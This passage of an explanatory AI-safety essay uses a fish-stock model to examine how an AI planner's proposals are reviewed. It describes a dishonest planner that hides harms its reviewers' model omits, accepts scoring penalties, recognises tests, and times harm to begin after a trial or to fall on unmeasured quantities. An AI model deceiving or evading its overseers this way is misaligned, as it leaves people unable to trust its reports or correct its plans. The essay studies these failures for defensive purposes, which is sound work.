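| An omitted mechanism | An omitted mechanism | Neither | A forecast that disagrees with the simulation |
| A modelled process | An omitted mechanism | Benefit and no harm | Nothing |

Suppose the managers of the fish stock have only model A, the real stock follows model B, and the planner knows this. If the planner proposes catching 60% of the fish each year, the benefit is a few large catches and the harm is extinction. Model A shows both, because the stock in it never grows by more than 50% a year. An ordinary simulation is enough to reject this plan.

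Now suppose disease has cut the stock to 25 and the planner proposes to stop fishing for some years. In model A, the stock recovers with or without the closure, so the only effect is that the fleet would lose its catch. The planner forecasts that without the closure the stock will fall to 24 next year, but model A predicts a rise to 34. The managers can see this disagreement and ask about it. Engineers had a similar signal with Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked on the chip but failed in simulation.

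A planner can't easily suppress this signal. If the planner reports the same forecast as model A, the closure looks pointless and the managers have no reason to approve it. To get the plan accepted, the planner must explain the threshold or persuade the managers to trust it without an explanation. The managers would be wise to insist on the explanation, which they can then test against old records of small stocks.

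Managers also question a plan at first if the model leaves out both its benefit and its harm. Suppose the planner wants to add a mineral to the water. The mineral makes fish gather to spawn, but it also feeds toxic algae. Model A contains neither effect, so the simulation shows no change. When the managers ask why the plan would work, the planner tells them about the spawning and they add it to the model. The simulation now shows the benefit but still omits the algae, so this partial repair has made the plan look better than before.

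The dangerous case is a plan whose benefit is included in the world model but whose harm is left out. The fleet owner's share of 0.25 is an example, and no forecast in his proposal looks unusual. A planner that wanted to cause harm would look for such plans. A planner with no bad intentions might also propose them if people rewarded it only for results in the simulation.

### Asking the planner what it knows

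Before approving a plan, reviewers could require the planner to list every process by which the plan might cause harm, including those outside the world model, and to give numerical forecasts of many quantities with and without the plan. An honest planner would report that a share of 0.25 will destroy the stock, and the dangerous case would become an open disagreement like the one about the closure.

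A dishonest planner can report what model A predicts. Reviewers could try to discourage this by scoring its forecasts against outcomes. Suppose the penalty is the squared error of the stated probability, and the planner privately gives collapse a 95% chance. It expects a penalty of about 0.05 if it reports 95% and about 0.86 if it reports 5%. But the larger penalty would come only after the stock is gone, and a planner that gains enough from the collapse will accept that penalty. Scoring also works only for quantities that someone measures.

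Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI would then know the diamond was gone, but the people would still see a diamond. The people want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" from what it knows.

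Two ways of answering look the same in training. The AI might report what it believes, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both give the right answer whenever people know it, so rewarding correct answers does not favour honesty over imitation. The two differ only where the AI knows something that people don't. A question about a mechanism that the reviewers' model omits is such a case, because an AI imitating the reviewers would give the answer their model suggests.

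Researchers can help address this by running tests in which they deliberately hide a mechanism, because they then know what the AI should disclose. If the AI withholds the mechanism, its disclosures are unreliable. If it reveals the mechanism, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for evaluations in general, since an AI might pass them by detecting features that occur only in tests.

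Another approach is to ask a different AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has argued for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the available data, estimate how probable each one is, and use them to answer questions, including how likely a plan is to cause harm. People could then block any plan whose estimated risk was too high.

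For the fish stock, suppose that such a system gives model A a 90% probability and model B 10%. It puts the chance that a share of 0.25 destroys the stock at 1% under model A and 99% under model B. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108,

or about 11%, so a limit of 5% would block the plan. A check against model A alone would have let it through. This is a real advantage, and it doesn't depend on the planner's honesty.

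The check depends on the system proposing model B. Without that theory, the estimated risk would be 1%. This is the earlier problem of whether an AI will suggest the right structure, except that the checking AI must also come up with the theories the planner has. That may be likely if both were trained on similar data, but it may not be if the planner is much more capable or has run experiments the checker hasn't seen. Developers would also have to show that training had produced a system without goals.

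### Disturbing the model without naming a cause

Engineers often test a design against forces whose origin they don't specify. Analysts could do the same with a plan by adding an unexplained loss to the fish stock and finding out how large it must be before the plan fails. If the extra loss is a constant share d each year, growth per head in model A under the cautious plan is

0.5(1 − N/100) − 0.05 − d.

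For a very small stock this is close to 0.45 − d, so the stock dies out only if d is at least 0.45 a year. If the share is 0.25 instead of 0.05, a d of 0.25 is enough. So the test correctly identifies the cautious plan as safer, without anyone having to think of a threshold.

However, model A overstates the safety margin by a factor of nine. In model B, growth per head never exceeds 10%, so under the cautious plan any constant extra loss above 0.05 a year destroys the stock, whatever its starting size.

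Analysts must also decide how large a disturbance is plausible. Suppose they have records only for stocks between 80 and 100, where the two models differ by at most 2.5 percentage points in growth per head. An analyst might reasonably test extra losses of up to 10% a year, four times that difference, and the stock in model A would recover from 25 every time. But at a stock of 25, the real effect of the threshold is equivalent to an extra loss of about 35% a year.

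A better test would allow larger disturbances where nobody has any data. If the unexplained loss at N = 25 can exceed 32.5%, the stock shrinks and the analyst sees the danger. But if the loss can reach 50% at every size below 80, the stock dies out even when nobody fishes, so every plan fails and the test can't help the analyst choose one. A useful test lies between these bounds, and finding it requires some idea of how fish behave when they are scarce. The loose bounds in the guaranteed safe AI proposal involve the same trade-off.

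Testing a plan under disturbances can't reveal harm to something the model doesn't represent. Suppose the fleet can use either of two nets that catch the same 5% of the stock, but one also drowns dolphins. Model A's only variable is the number of fish, N, which follows the same path with both nets under any disturbance an analyst chooses. Either both nets meet a specification written in terms of N or neither does, so the analyst can't find out which net is harmful by searching over disturbances.

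The analyst could add dolphins to the model, but only after thinking of them. A more general precaution is to limit how much a plan may change, for example by capping the area it affects or banning new substances. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. These limits can block harms that nobody has imagined, but they also block many good plans. People still have to choose what to count as a change, and a limit on the weight of fish landed, for example, would not distinguish between the two nets.

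### Small trials that people can reverse

Even if model A lacks a mechanism that exists in the world, managers could try the share of 0.25 for a while, compare the stock with the model's forecast, and stop if the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring with a backup, which here would be the old fishing plan. The table starts from a stock of 88.

| Years at a share of 0.25 | Stock predicted by model A | Stock in model B |
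|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 74 |
| 2 | 68 | 63 |
| 3 | 63 | 54 |
| 5 | 57 | 39 |
| 8 | 53 | 21 |

After one year, a survey with a 3% error could not detect the difference between the two. After three years, the gap is about 14%, which the survey would easily detect. The managers can still save the stock by returning to the old share within about six years, or by a complete halt within about eight. A trial with yearly surveys would therefore reveal this omission in time, although no run of model A could.

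The managers could not have worked out those deadlines in advance, because in model A every trial is reversible. They might also prefer a gentler trial, such as raising the share from 0.05 to 0.07. That would be safe in both models, and the stock would settle at 86 in model A and 82 in model B. But a trial that stays far from a threshold provides little evidence about it. If the stock settled at 82, the managers could account for the small difference by lowering r in model A from 0.5 to about 0.39, and a stock of 25 still recovers in that version of the model.

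Some harms appear too late for any practical trial. A company that released a few tonnes of CFCs in the 1930s and watched the ozone layer for ten years would have seen no damage, because the air still contained too little chlorine. Other actions, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself, are irreversible at any scale. A planner that knows how long a trial will last and what the reviewers will measure can also choose a plan whose harm begins after the trial ends or affects something they don't measure.
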